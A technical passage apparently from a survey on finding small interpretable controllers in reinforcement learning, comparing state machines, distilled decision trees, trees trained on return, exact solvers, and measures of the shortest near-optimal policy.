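Some policies require memory more than better tests in the tree. For example, a car may leave a tight parking space by moving forward, then back, then forward again. At the same spot, it may have to drive forward on one leg and backward on the next, and a tree whose only input is the current position cannot distinguish the two legs.

Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, used state machines for such tasks. A state machine has a few modes, each with its own simple action rule, and conditions for switching between them. Their parking policy works as follows:

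1. Drive forward and to the left until the car in front is 0.31 m away.
2. Reverse and steer to the right until the car behind is 0.33 m away.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until there is room to leave.
4. Drive forward and to the right until the car is parallel to the lane.

The program stays the same length however many maneuvers the car needs, whereas a fixed list of actions grows with each one. Inala and colleagues tested this by making the tasks harder after training. In parking, they trained on gaps of 12 to 13.5 m between the other two cars and tested on gaps of 11 to 12 m. They trained a simulated quadcopter on a 40 m obstacle course and tested it on an 80 m one. In cart-pole, training episodes lasted 5 seconds, and test episodes lasted 300 seconds with a pole twice as long.

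Each policy was scored by the share of 1,000 runs that stayed safe and reached the goal. State machines with two to four modes succeeded on every test run in four of the six main tasks. In the other two, both quadcopter courses, they sometimes collided near the end. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning mostly did well on the training versions but carried over to the harder ones in only two tasks, the pendulum and the swimmer. LSTMs, which are networks with built-in memory, often failed even in training. An LSTM can in principle store which leg of the maneuver the car is on, so its failure is stronger evidence of a problem with learning than of a limit on what networks can represent.

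*Programmatic* learning also failed when the researchers optimized the state machines directly for return. These machines did poorly even in training, although the same language contained the successful ones. Learning succeeded with a teacher that adapted to the student. For each starting state, an optimizer with a model of the physics computed a sequence of actions, with a penalty for straying from the current state machine. The researchers then fitted a new machine to these sequences and repeated the cycle 2 to 13 times. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) extends the idea by using whole programs as modes and also reports success on tasks longer than those in training.

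### The 2025 re-examination

Results like these led many researchers to conclude that programs generalize better than networks. Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined experiments from four papers and traced part of this advantage to the inputs and the reward.

In the racing simulator, the original network drove the easier training track in 54 seconds and the program took 61. Networks trained with half the reward for speed took 77 seconds. Of 30 such networks, 13 learned to complete the track, and 76% and 69% of those also finished the two unfamiliar tracks, where the original network had crashed. On a harder track, only 4 of 15 networks learned to complete a lap, but all 4 finished both unfamiliar tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that the programs generalized because they drove slowly, and that better-optimized programs would crash too. If so, the programs generalized better because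 they had failed to earn more reward in training.

In the grid worlds, the original networks either observed the whole grid or used an LSTM. The new networks observed only the neighboring cells and their own last action. The last action matters because on a staircase, for example, the cells around the agent look the same on the way up and on the way down. These networks trained on grids of at most 12 by 12 cells and were tested on grids of 100 by 100. They earned full scores on four of the five tasks, including two where the programs had scored only 0.21 and 0.45. On the fifth task, collecting markers, neither the networks nor the programs worked on the large grid. In these tasks, one extra input replaced a program's memory, and Rajabpour and colleagues note that with this input even a decision tree could represent the back-and-forth of the parking task.

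Parking was the hardest task for both kinds of policy:

| | State machines (30 runs) | Networks (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, narrower gaps | 16% | 18% |
| Runs that solved all 100 training starts | 6% | 40% |
| Runs that solved all 100 test starts | 6% | 0% |

The two successful state machines show that the language can express a policy that solves all the sampled starts, so the search caused the 28 failures. This is compatible with the earlier paper's perfect score, because Inala and colleagues trained each method five times and kept the run that did best in training.

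Rajabpour and colleagues argue that benchmarks should use tasks that require data structures networks struggle to learn, such as stacks and queues. Their example is SparseMaze, a maze with corridors two cells wide, where following a wall does not work and the agent has to remember where it has been. Networks with memory scored 0.09 on the 20-by-20 training mazes. A language model that repeatedly rewrote candidate programs found breadth-first search, which explores the maze outward from the start using a queue, after 21 rounds. This program scored 1.00 on the training mazes and on 100-by-100 mazes.

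This example has the flaw that the paper finds in earlier work. The winning program reads the position of every wall and of the goal, and computes the whole route before it moves. But the paper describes the task as one for an agent that senses only the cells around it, and acknowledges that breadth-first search assumes the agent can jump between distant cells. The gap in scores therefore reflects the inputs as well as the language. It is plausible that a queue is needed, but a fair test would give the network the same map.

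### When the teacher changes with the language

Comparing two languages is most informative when the task, the inputs, the reward and the teacher stay the same. The dtControl experiments come closest, because every tree reproduces the same controller. INTERPRETER's comparison keeps the teacher fixed but mixes the class gap with the imitation and search gaps, as the Tennis results show. The state-machine experiments change the language, the teacher and the training algorithm together. Their success shows that good short programs exist for those tasks, but not how much each change contributed. The same problem affects methods such as PROPEL, which adapt the teacher to the student.

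In the two-route example, a one-leaf copy of the wide-route teacher earns more reward than a four-leaf copy of the narrow-route teacher. A four-leaf tree can represent every one-leaf policy, so the best four-leaf policy is at least as good as the best one-leaf policy, and the difference comes entirely from the teachers.

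## Small policies that copying the teacher misses

A task can have a small, near-optimal tree that distillation never produces. The teacher's policy may be far more complicated than the task requires, so copying it leads away from the small tree. The fitting algorithm may also fail to find the small tree. In both cases, an engineer can keep the student language and its verifier and change only the training.

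### Why a teacher can be more complicated than its task

When two policies earn the same return, reinforcement learning does not favor the simpler one, so the network learns whichever one its starting weights and exploration happen to lead to.

Some of the extra complexity comes from states where several actions are equally good. Suppose a controller moves along a row of 16 cells and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the end. In every cell, actions A and B both move it one cell forward. The teacher happens to alternate, taking A in the first cell, B in the second, and so on. Each leaf of a tree that tests the cell number assigns one action to an unbroken run of cells, so the tree needs 16 leaves to copy this teacher. A single action matches the teacher in at most (n + 1)/2 cells of a run of n, so a four-leaf tree matches it in at most (16 + 4)/2 = 10 cells. A tree that always takes A has one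 leaf and matches the teacher in only eight cells, but it is optimal.

The poor copy loses no return here, because any choice between A and B earns the full amount. An engineer who required high fidelity would end up with 16 leaves and might conclude that the task needs them.

Imitating the teacher can lower return when a small tree has to spend its leaves on cells where the choice of action doesn't matter instead of cells where it does. In a variant of the example, the row has a 17th cell in the middle, where only a third action, C, keeps the episode going. C ends the episode everywhere else. The teacher chooses C in the middle cell, B in the cells on either side of it, and alternates between A and B in the rest. A three-leaf tree that chooses C in the middle cell and A everywhere else is optimal, but it matches the teacher in only 9 of the 17 cells. The best three-leaf imitator matches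 10. It chooses A in the first seven cells, B in the middle three and A in the last seven, so it fails in the middle cell and earns 0.

VIPER's weights don't help, because the worst action loses the whole return in every cell, so all the weights are equal. More rounds of DAgger don't help either, because they add copies of the first nine cells to the data and the wrong tree stays one match ahead.

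A network also outputs an action in states that its own policy never reaches. Training never used rewards to correct those outputs, yet a method that copies the whole policy has to reproduce them. Andriushchenko and colleagues prepared optimal policies for dtControl, a tool that turns a stored controller into an equivalent tree. When they deleted the goal states and the states that the policy cannot reach, some trees were five to ten times smaller.

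One of their tasks has about a million states. dtControl's tree for it still had 393,000 nodes after this cleanup, although a tree with a single leaf is also optimal. That leaf names one action, and the controller picks an available action at random wherever the named one is unavailable. Nearly all of the larger tree therefore recorded choices that made no difference. This teacher came from an exact solver, so the example shows how large the excess can be but not how common it is in neural networks.

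### Counting the pieces of a trained network

ReLU networks divide the state space into regions and apply one linear formula within each. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) counted how many region boundaries a policy crosses during an episode. They trained networks of 18 shapes, with 32 to 192 neurons, on HalfCheetah, Walker, Swimmer and Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They tracked this count throughout training, always along the final policy's path.

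On HalfCheetah, the number of crossings rose by about 50% during training, so about two-thirds of the final count was there before training. The count was also roughly proportional to the number of neurons, as crossings per neuron differed by no more than 30% between network shapes. A network with 192 neurons therefore crosses about six times as many boundaries as one with 32, although both sizes earned close to the best known returns.

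This indirectly supports the claim that much of a teacher's complexity comes from the network and not from the task. Neighboring regions can have nearly identical formulas, and then the number of regions overstates how complicated the policy is. A better test would be to find a policy with far fewer pieces that earns as much reward.

### Translating a network exactly

Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, come close to such a test by converting networks into oblique trees without any loss. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Checking whether a first-layer neuron's sum is positive is therefore an oblique test of the state. Once the tree has determined which first-layer sums are positive, the sums in the next layer are also weighted sums of the state,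 so checking whether they are positive is an oblique test too. The tree tests the neurons one by one, and each leaf contains a linear formula for the action.

Their example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three hidden neurons that compute these sums:

- first: −2.7x₁ − 0.8x₂ − 0.4
- second: 0.2x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.6
- third: x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2

The network's output is −2 times the first neuron's value, minus 2.4 times the second's, plus 1.2 times the third's, plus 1.4. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5, only the third neuron is on. The leaf for that case contains 1.2(x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2) + 1.4, which simplifies to 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84 and gives 3.5, the same as the network.

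The translation has perfect fidelity, but a network with n hidden neurons can need 2ⁿ leaves, or more than four billion for 32 neurons. Orfanos and Lelis therefore keep only the paths that the policy uses when it runs. Over 100 episodes, their 32-neuron networks used from about 200 on-off patterns on Swimmer to about 5,000 on BipedalWalker, a two-legged walker in two dimensions. The pruned tree matches the network only on those patterns, so a proof about the tree doesn't cover the network's behavior on other patterns.

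They also trained networks small enough to translate in full. These produce trees of depth six, with at most 64 leaves. On five of eight tasks, the small policies earned at least 90% of what the 32-neuron policies earned, or more than they did:

| Task | Depth-six tree | 32 neurons, pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 271 |
| Pendulum | −137 | −142 |
| Hopper | 3,715 | 3,749 |
| BipedalWalker | 297 | 301 |
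| Walker2d | 4,797 | 5,238 |
| Ant | 4,263 | 5,665 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,741 | 11,428 |
| Reacher | −4.8 | −3.7 |

On the first five tasks, most of the larger network's pieces were unnecessary. The extra neurons did help on Ant, HalfCheetah and Reacher (a robot arm that reaches for a target). Since 32 neurons can represent anything that six can, the Swimmer result also shows that a larger network can train badly.

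On the continuous version of MountainCar, Orfanos and Lelis trained an even smaller policy, a network with one hidden neuron. After they dropped the minor terms from its translation, the policy was to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving. It scored 92.2, above the 90 needed to solve the task. On Pendulum, they added a penalty on large weights to favor simplicity directly. The resulting policy had one hidden neuron and PID formulas at its leaves, and it scored −162.6, somewhat lower than the depth-six tree.

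### A teacher that moves toward the student

A complicated teacher can still be a useful guide. In 2018 Verma and colleagues tested this with their racing programs, which they found by neurally directed program search (NDPS). NDPS lists program templates similar to the current program and tunes the numbers in each template to match the network's actions as closely as possible. It then drives with the best program to collect more data, as DAgger does, and repeats.

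On the easier of two tracks, the network took 54 seconds per lap, the NDPS program took 62, and a program found without the network took 127. On the harder track, the network took 110 seconds and the NDPS program 159, while a 12-hour search without the network found no program that could complete the race. Verma and colleagues explain that distance from the network's actions is an easier target than return, which varies irregularly from one program to the next.

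Their later method, PROPEL, keeps this guidance but ties the teacher to the student. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a repeated cycle:

1. Start with a program or tree π.
2. Update: hold π fixed, add a neural network f to its output, and train f on return. The combined controller outputs π(s) + λf(s), where a small λ keeps it close to π.
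3. Projection: treat the combined controller as the teacher, and fit a new π to it with DAgger.
4. Go back to step 2.

Each round's teacher is the current student plus a correction, so it should be easier to follow than a network trained alone. Verma and colleagues prove that the average cost of the students over T rounds exceeds the cost of the best program in the class by at most a constant times

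σ√(1/T + ε) + β,

where σ measures the noise in the training updates, β their bias and ε the error in the projection step. Since the comparison is with the best program in the class, accurate steps and many rounds would close the imitation and search gaps. However, the proof assumes that the cost is convex, which means that the average of two policies never costs more than the average of their two costs. Driving violates this, since at a fork the average of "steer left" and "steer right" is to go straight into the divider.

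Verma and colleagues compared PROPEL's trees with trees that VIPER copied from a fixed network, on five tracks of a racing simulator. The table gives the median lap time over 25 runs and the share of runs that crashed. It omits the time if more than half crashed.

| Track | Copied tree | PROPEL tree, started from a hand-written controller | PROPEL tree, started from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
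| G-Track | 84 s, 24% | 78 s, 4% | 78 s, 16% |
| E-Road | 88 s, 28% | 79 s, 4% | 85 s, 4% |
| Aalborg | 111 s, 40% | 110 s, 16% | –, 56% |
| Ruudskogen | –, 68% | 119 s, 24% | –, 68% |
| Alpine-2 | –, 92% | 236 s, 36% | –, 92% |

The last column is a fairer comparison than the middle one, where PROPEL looks far better but had help from a hand-written PID controller that the copied trees lacked. That controller is slow, taking 313 seconds on G-Track, but it never crashes. The copied trees crashed in exactly the same share of runs as the networks they copied. In the last column, PROPEL improved the lap time and the crash rate on two tracks, crashed more often on Aalborg and made no difference on the other two.

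On two classic control tasks the gains look much larger. On continuous MountainCar, the copied tree scored 65, PROPEL's tree 97 and the network 97. On Pendulum the scores, in the same order, were −394, −139 and −133. Yet Ringer and Tokic's copied trees matched their teacher's 94 on continuous MountainCar and scored −207 on Pendulum. Tree sizes and training details differ between the studies, but much of PROPEL's advantage on these tasks probably comes from weak copies in the 2019 comparison. Orfanos and Lelis left PROPEL out of their tests because Qiu and Zhu had found that NDPS did better on simulated robots.

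### Training trees on return

A more drastic change is to train without a teacher. Qiu and Zhu's method, π-PRL, trains a soft tree, in which each test sends a state partly down both branches. The return then varies smoothly with the tree's parameters, so ordinary gradient methods can improve them. But every state passes through every branch, so computation grows exponentially with depth, and Qiu and Zhu stopped at depth six.

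Orfanos and Lelis ran NDPS and π-PRL in the same student language, with oblique tests and a linear formula at each leaf. The table also repeats the returns of their own depth-six trees.

| Task | Copied from a network (NDPS) | Trained on return (π-PRL) | Translated from a small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,569 | 10,773 | 7,741 |
| Hopper | 1,646 | 3,535 | 3,715 |
| Walker2d | 3,672 | 5,178 | 4,797 |
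| Ant | 4,875 | 5,680 | 4,263 |
| Swimmer | 335 | 340 | 366 |
| BipedalWalker | 273 | 274 | 297 |
| Pendulum | −147 | −145 | −137 |
| Reacher | −5.8 | −5.1 | −4.8 |

On HalfCheetah, π-PRL's tree earned about 7,200 more than the copy. The language could therefore express a much better policy than the one NDPS found, and the imitation and search gaps together account for at least that much of the copy's loss. The difference is also large on Hopper and Walker2d. The copy lost little on the last four tasks, so poor imitation on one robot doesn't imply poor imitation on another.

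The HalfCheetah tree also scored higher than Ringer and Tokic's teacher, which scored 8,898, and more than twice as high as their 1,024-leaf copy, although the versions of the task may differ. But its 64 leaves are not really small. HalfCheetah has 17 inputs and six motors, so each leaf can hold 108 numbers, and all 64 together can hold nearly 7,000.

SYMPOL, introduced in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, trains axis-aligned trees with a fixed output at each leaf, which are easier to verify. Each threshold test gives either 0 or 1, so a small change to the threshold usually has no effect and doesn't show which direction would improve the policy. SYMPOL uses the real test to choose actions but computes updates as if the test were a smooth S-shaped curve. A neural network estimates future return during training, but the finished policy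 does not use it. Changing a test near the top of the tree redirects many states at once, which makes training unstable, so SYMPOL collects more experience between updates as training goes on.

SYMPOL's trees had 50 nodes on average. The study compared them with trees copied from a network, which averaged 60 nodes at depth 5 and 292 at depth 8. On Pendulum, SYMPOL earned −323, against −1,251 for the depth-5 copy and −854 for the depth-8 copy. On LunarLander it earned −57, against −197 and −150. All three did about equally well on the continuous MountainCar, and the deeper copy was slightly ahead on Acrobot. At these sizes, training on return was sometimes much better than copying and never much worse. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats the comparison and observes that trees suit categorical inputs best.

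The SYMPOL researchers describe their trees as free of information loss because they use the same policy they train. This avoids the loss from converting a network into a tree, but training can still miss the best tree in the class. On LunarLander, the neural network earned 241, almost 300 more than SYMPOL's tree. Ringer and Tokic's copy with up to 1,024 leaves earned 233, and on the version with continuous engine thrust, one of their pruned trees still earned 206 with only 32 leaves. The best small tree for LunarLander may therefore be much better than the one SYMPOL found.

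### Exact solvers

Training on return can find better trees, but only an exact solver can prove that no better tree exists. OMDT, the solver of Vos and Verwer, uses a variable x(s, a) for how often the controller takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. The return is the sum of each x(s, a) times its reward. A balance equation for each state requires its total frequency to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals.

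Without a tree, this is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The tree adds yes-or-no variables for the test at each node and the action at each leaf. Further constraints send every state down the tree and set x(s, a) to zero unless a is the action at the leaf s reaches. The solver explores combinations of these choices and keeps an upper bound on the return of every tree it has not ruled out. When the return of the best tree found reaches that bound, the solver has proved that tree optimal.

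OMDT's trees with seven decision nodes scored at least 0.92 in 8 of the 13 tasks, on the scale where 1 is the unrestricted optimum. Exact copies of the full optimal policy were often orders of magnitude larger. On a task where a robot crosses a block of 5 × 5 × 5 cells, the exact copy needed 68 decision nodes, but OMDT's seven-node tree did equally well.

The clearest case against copying is a 12-by-12 frozen lake, where OMDT's tree scored 0.68 and VIPER's scored 0.19. The optimal teacher often walks down the right side of the lake, and VIPER's tree used some of its eight leaves to copy the teacher there. But VIPER's tree never reached that side. It had too few leaves left for the side it did reach, and fell into holes. OMDT's tree followed a simpler route and used its leaves along it.

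OMDT did better than VIPER on eight of the 13 tasks, tied on three and did worse on two. One of the two was tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, where VIPER scored 0.80 and OMDT only 0.43 after two hours. A tree of the allowed size can therefore score at least 0.80, but OMDT had not found one. Encoding the game's 2,424 states took about 61,000 variables and 218,000 constraints. The solver did not finish on any of the five tasks where its trees fell well short of the optimum, so these low scores don't show that seven nodes are too few.

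The 2025 tool of Andriushchenko and colleagues, dtPaynt, avoids putting the whole problem into one program. It works on a family of trees at a time:

1. In each state, allow every action that some tree in the family would choose there.
2. Solve this relaxed task with a standard method. No tree in the family can do better than its solution.
3. If the solution is no better than the best tree found so far, discard the whole family.
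4. Otherwise, use a logic solver to check whether one tree in the family can represent the solution. If so, it becomes the new best tree.
5. If not, split the family in two and repeat the steps for each half.

The tool starts with trees of depth 0 and works up, because good small trees let it discard families of larger ones early. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared it with OMDT on 21 tasks, with trees up to depth 8 and 20 minutes per run. On the ten smaller tasks, the two did about equally well. On the 11 larger ones, which had up to 10,000 states, OMDT was never better at any depth and often found trees barely better than a random policy.

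They also compared dtPaynt's trees with dtControl's copies of an optimal policy. On an inventory task, dtPaynt found a tree with one-sixteenth as many nodes and the same return, so the copy's extra nodes reflected complexity in the teacher's policy that the task didn't require. On a model of a consensus protocol, dtPaynt's tree had ten decision nodes and was about 38 times smaller than the copy, but it scored 0.93. Part of that reduction came from accepting a slightly worse policy.

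dtPaynt has limits too. Most runs reached the 20-minute limit, so the trees they returned are good but not proven optimal. On tasks that seem to need trees deeper than 8, it stayed well below the optimum, and on one maze its tree scored 0.76. It handles models with a million states only if a small tree is good enough. Like OMDT, it also needs a complete model of the task.

For tasks that need large trees, Andriushchenko and colleagues instead used dtPaynt to shrink an existing copy. They started with dtControl's tree for a network protocol with 1.5 million states and searched for smaller replacements for one subtree at a time, allowing a total loss of 1%. In 30 minutes the tree shrank from 236 decision nodes to 22. A second tree, for a larger version of the consensus task, shrank only from 841 to 452 in an hour. Copying a teacher and then searching for a smaller policy near the copy may work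 better than either method alone.

### Why small trees are hard to find

Most distillation methods fit trees with CART, which chooses one threshold at a time without looking ahead. As a result, VIPER's tree scored 0.34 on the XOR task, although a tree of the same depth scores 1.00. Vos and Verwer cite a 1996 result by Michael Kearns that such greedy methods can produce arbitrarily bad trees.

Trying every tree isn't practical either. On the 4 by 4 frozen lake, there are six possible tests for each node and four possible actions for each leaf. A tree of depth 3 has seven nodes and eight leaves, which gives 6⁷ × 4⁸, or about 18 billion trees. At depth 4 there are about 2 × 10²¹. For any fixed depth, the number of trees grows only as a power of the number of tests, so the search is hard in principle because the tree can grow with the problem.

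Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that building an optimal decision tree is NP-complete. Andriushchenko and colleagues adapted the proof to control. They start from exact cover, the problem of deciding whether some of the three-element sets in a given list together contain every element exactly once. They turn each element into a state that needs its own action, and let the tree test which sets an element belongs to. A tree of a certain depth reaches the goal with probability above one half only if an exact cover exists. A fast method for finding such trees would therefore also solve exact cover and every other problem in NP quickly.

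This result assumes only that P and NP differ, which is still an open question. It rules out an algorithm whose running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, but it does not show that the time must grow exponentially. That stronger conclusion usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes how an OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis that month with a machine-checked proof. Claims that finding small trees must take exponential time are therefore no longer supported if they relied on the hypothesis.

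Results that rest on weaker assumptions still hold. In 1996 Thomas Hancock and colleagues showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a tree close to the smallest, unless every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, one whose running time is 2 to a power of log n. The refutation does not by itself provide algorithms that fast. It also does not give engineers a faster way to find trees, because translating a tree problem into 3-SAT can add enough variables to cancel the saving.

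## Measuring the shortest near-optimal policy

The fourth explanation is that no good policy has a short program in any reasonable language. Even a perfect search over trees could not settle this, because a task without a small tree may still have a short program in another language. Testing it requires a measure of length that covers languages other than trees.

### Language, time limit and tolerance

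For a given task, let K_L(t, ε) be the length in bits of the shortest program in language L that chooses each action within t computing steps and achieves a return of at least J* − ε. The program may keep memory between decisions.

If the student class consists of all programs in L of at most k bits that meet the time limit, then the class gap is at most ε exactly when this length, K_L(t, ε), is at most k. The fourth explanation holds if K_L(t, ε) is large in every reasonable language, for a time limit and tolerance that an engineer could accept.

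Raising t or ε never increases the length, because every program that qualified before still qualifies. The length can drop suddenly. On the road whose 1,000 turns come from coin tosses, with the wide route open, it falls from about 1,000 bits to the few needed for "always right" once the tolerance reaches 1.

The time limit matters if the turns follow the binary digits of π instead. A short program can compute the digits, but known methods take more steps for later digits. Under a tight time limit, the controller has to store the digits it cannot compute in time, so a longer road needs a longer controller.

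### A short program that plans

Without a time limit, almost any task has a short near-optimal policy, which consists of a general-purpose planner and a simulator of the task. A simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and returns a possible next state and the reward. Sparse sampling, a 1999 algorithm by Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng, shows how such a planner can work:

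1. From the current state, simulate each action C times.
2. From each resulting state, simulate each action C times again, and continue to a depth of H steps.
3. Work backwards from the deepest states. The estimated value of an action is its average reward plus the discounted average value of the states it led to, and the value of a state is that of its best action.
4. Take the action with the highest estimated value in the current state.

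The running time does not depend on the number of states, but with k actions, C samples of each and a horizon of H steps, the planner makes about (kC)^H simulator calls per decision. If the discount factor is 0.99, rewards more than 458 steps ahead make up less than 1% of the largest possible return. With two actions and ten samples of each, planning 458 steps ahead takes about 10^596 calls. Kearns, Mansour and Ng also proved that any planner that has only a simulator to sample from needs a number of calls that grows exponentially with H in the worst case.

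The planner fits on a page, and a tighter tolerance adds only the few bits needed to write larger values of C and H. Without a time limit, the shortest near-optimal policy is therefore never much longer than the simulator. Its length then reflects how complicated the environment is and is a poor measure of how hard it is to act well there. For example, a few pages of code can play perfect chess by searching every line of play, but no computer can finish the search.

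A time limit rules such programs out. If a controller acts 20 times a second on a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the limit t is 50 million steps per action. A program that plans a few actions ahead may still fit within the limit, but its length then includes the simulator. A controller that calls an installed simulator, as some programs written by coding agents do, looks short only because its language includes the simulator as a command.

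### Changing the language

Between general-purpose languages, the choice changes the length by at most a constant. Suppose an interpreter for language B, written in language A, takes c bits. Any program in B then becomes a program in A if the interpreter is placed in front of it. If the interpreter needs s steps for each step in B, then

K_A(st, ε) ≤ K_B(t, ε) + c.

The constant c is the same for every task. The usual theorem has no time limit. Under a time limit, the comparison has to allow for the slower interpreter.

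If c is 50,000 bits, the choice of language hardly matters for a road with ten million random turns. But a cart-pole rule may take only 300 bits in B, and the inequality guarantees only that some program in A has at most 50,300 bits. Most controllers that engineers want to verify are small enough for the choice of language to matter, so a claim about their length should name the language. A direct translation of a small controller is usually far shorter than one that includes a whole interpreter.

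The inequality also makes "reasonable" precise. Languages are reasonable if they have short interpreters in one another. A language with a built-in command that runs the network fails this test, because any interpreter for it has to contain the network.

This rule holds for trees in only one direction. A short Python program can interpret any tree, so Python programs never need to be much longer than trees. But no tree can interpret Python, so the road with evenly spaced turns needs only one line of code, while a tree for it can need arbitrarily many leaves. Networks are closer to programs. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) measures a network's length in a notation that abbreviates repeated parts, and proves that a network can encode a simple program at a length bounded in terms of the program's length and number of variables.

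### Why a failed search proves nothing

Any near-optimal program, however it was found, gives an upper bound on the shortest length, but a failed search doesn't give a lower bound because it may have missed a program that works.

Without a time limit, no algorithm can compute the shortest length in general. Suppose a program S could. A controller could then go through all possible coin-toss roads in order, use S to find the first one that needs a program of more than a million bits, and steer along that road. This controller is only a few lines longer than S. If S is shorter than about a million bits, the controller is shorter than the shortest program that can steer that road, which is a contradiction. If S is longer, the same argument works with a large enough number in place of a million.

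With a time limit, the argument fails because this controller would take too long. For a finite task with a known model, one could in principle evaluate every program, stopping each after t steps per decision. But there are about 10^72 programs of 240 bits, which is only 30 characters of code. In practice a lower bound needs a mathematical proof, which for general programs leads to the unsolved problem of circuit lower bounds.

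### Numbering random controllers

Random guessing gives a simple upper bound on the length of the shortest near-optimal policy. Suppose a fraction p of randomly drawn controllers succeeds. If a pseudo-random generator that always produces the same sequence draws the controllers, the position of the first success identifies a working controller. The chance that the first N draws all fail is (1 − p)^N, so the first success usually comes within a few multiples of 1/p, and its position takes about log₂(1/p) bits to write down. For p = 1/1,000 this is about 10 bits, plus two or three more to allow for an unlucky sequence. The total also includes the code that turns a number into weights and runs the network.

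In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) measured p on five classic control tasks. For each task they generated 10,000 networks of each of three sizes, drawing every weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ran each network for 20 episodes. On the 200-step version of cart-pole, more than 3% of the smallest networks, which have eight weights and no hidden layer, had an average score above 195. About five bits are therefore enough to pick out a good one, whereas storing eight weights at 32 bits each takes 256 bits.

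On continuous MountainCar, the best network with two hidden layers scored 96.1, above the 90 that counts as solving the task. At most ten of the 10,000 networks scored above 73.5, so specifying one of them by its index takes 10 to 13 bits. No network solved Pendulum, Acrobot or standard MountainCar.

These failures don't show that the tasks are complex. The best random network on Pendulum scored −635, but Orfanos and Lelis trained a tree of depth six that scores −137. On the continuous MountainCar, no random network without a hidden layer scored above 0, yet accelerating in the direction of motion solves the task. A network without a hidden layer can do nearly that if its weight on velocity is large. The car's speed never exceeds 0.07, so a velocity weight of ordinary size produces very little force. The fraction p depends on the distribution of the weights as well as on the task.

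Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, apply the same idea to a trained network. They estimate how likely random initialization is to produce a network that behaves almost identically to it. For a language model with 31 million weights, the probability is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to 1.2 billion bits. The weights take up only about one billion bits at 32 bits each, so storing the network gives a tighter upper bound. Their estimator tends to put the probability too low, and matching one particular network is harder than finding any network that performs the task.

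### Linear rules and sine waves

Researchers have found policies much simpler than the usual networks for the simulated robots on which distilled trees lose return. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained linear policies, in which each motor command is a weighted sum of the observations. Their method, augmented random search (ARS), runs one episode with a random change added to the weights and another with the same change subtracted, then moves the weights toward the version with the higher return.

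Their linear policies beat the approximate published results of SAC, a leading algorithm for training neural controllers, on Hopper (3,306 against 3,000) and Walker2d (4,205 against 3,500). They did worse on Ant (2,072 against 2,500) and much worse on HalfCheetah (5,024 against 11,500). On Humanoid, a simulated person, a linear policy reached a return of over 11,500, the highest reported at the time. But Humanoid gives a reward of 5 for each step without a fall, so a policy that stands still for 1,000 steps gets almost 5,000.

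The gaits also included hopping on one leg and walking backwards. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which discusses the same experiments, suggests that these benchmarks may reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning to walk sensibly. A short policy for a simulated robot is therefore weak evidence about real robots.

*An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues, 2023) went further and used a policy that receives no observations. Each joint follows a sine wave with its own amplitude, offset and phase, and all joints share two speeds, one for each half of the wave. A search algorithm tunes these numbers using only the total return of each episode.

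Swimmer needs only a short policy, which swings its two joints at 0.62 cycles per second with equal amplitude, one 0.95 of a cycle ahead of the other. This policy scored 356, against 240 for SAC and 366 for the best tree of Orfanos and Lelis. A standard feedback formula turns the policy's target positions into motor torques. Raffin and colleagues count this formula as part of the environment because real robots usually come with one. Counting it as part of the policy would add a line of code and two numbers.

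Ignoring the sensors hurts the sine waves on the other robots. They earned 1,241 on Hopper and 1,508 on Walker2d, against 4,039 and 3,192 for SAC, and they cannot recover from a push. But on a real four-legged robot with springs in its joints, they walked at 0.36 meters per second. SAC's network reached 0.81 in simulation but only 0.04 on the real robot, because its commands changed too abruptly for the motors.

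For HalfCheetah, these results and the earlier trees give upper bounds at several tolerances:

| Policy for HalfCheetah | Numbers stored | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Sine waves | 19 | 2,400, or 4,003 with three times the training |
| Linear policy | 108 | 5,024 |
| Ringer and Tokic's copied tree, 1,024 leaves | about 7,000 | 5,023 |
| Qiu and Zhu's tree trained on return, up to 64 linear leaves | up to 8,000 | 10,773 |

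The counts follow from the robot's 17 inputs and six motors. The versions of the simulated robot may differ. The linear policy matches the copied tree with less than a fiftieth of the numbers, so sums of observations are evidently a better language for this task than single thresholds, at least up to a return of 5,000. The last 5,000 or so points seem to require a much longer policy, but these lengths are only upper bounds, and a shorter policy with a return above 10,000 may exist.

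### Short descriptions of large networks

A network with many weights can have a short description if most of its weights don't need particular values. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a puzzle. A list of 1,000 numbers is divided into ten groups of 100, and each group must add up to a given total. Only the ten sums have to be right, so the other 990 degrees of freedom are irrelevant.

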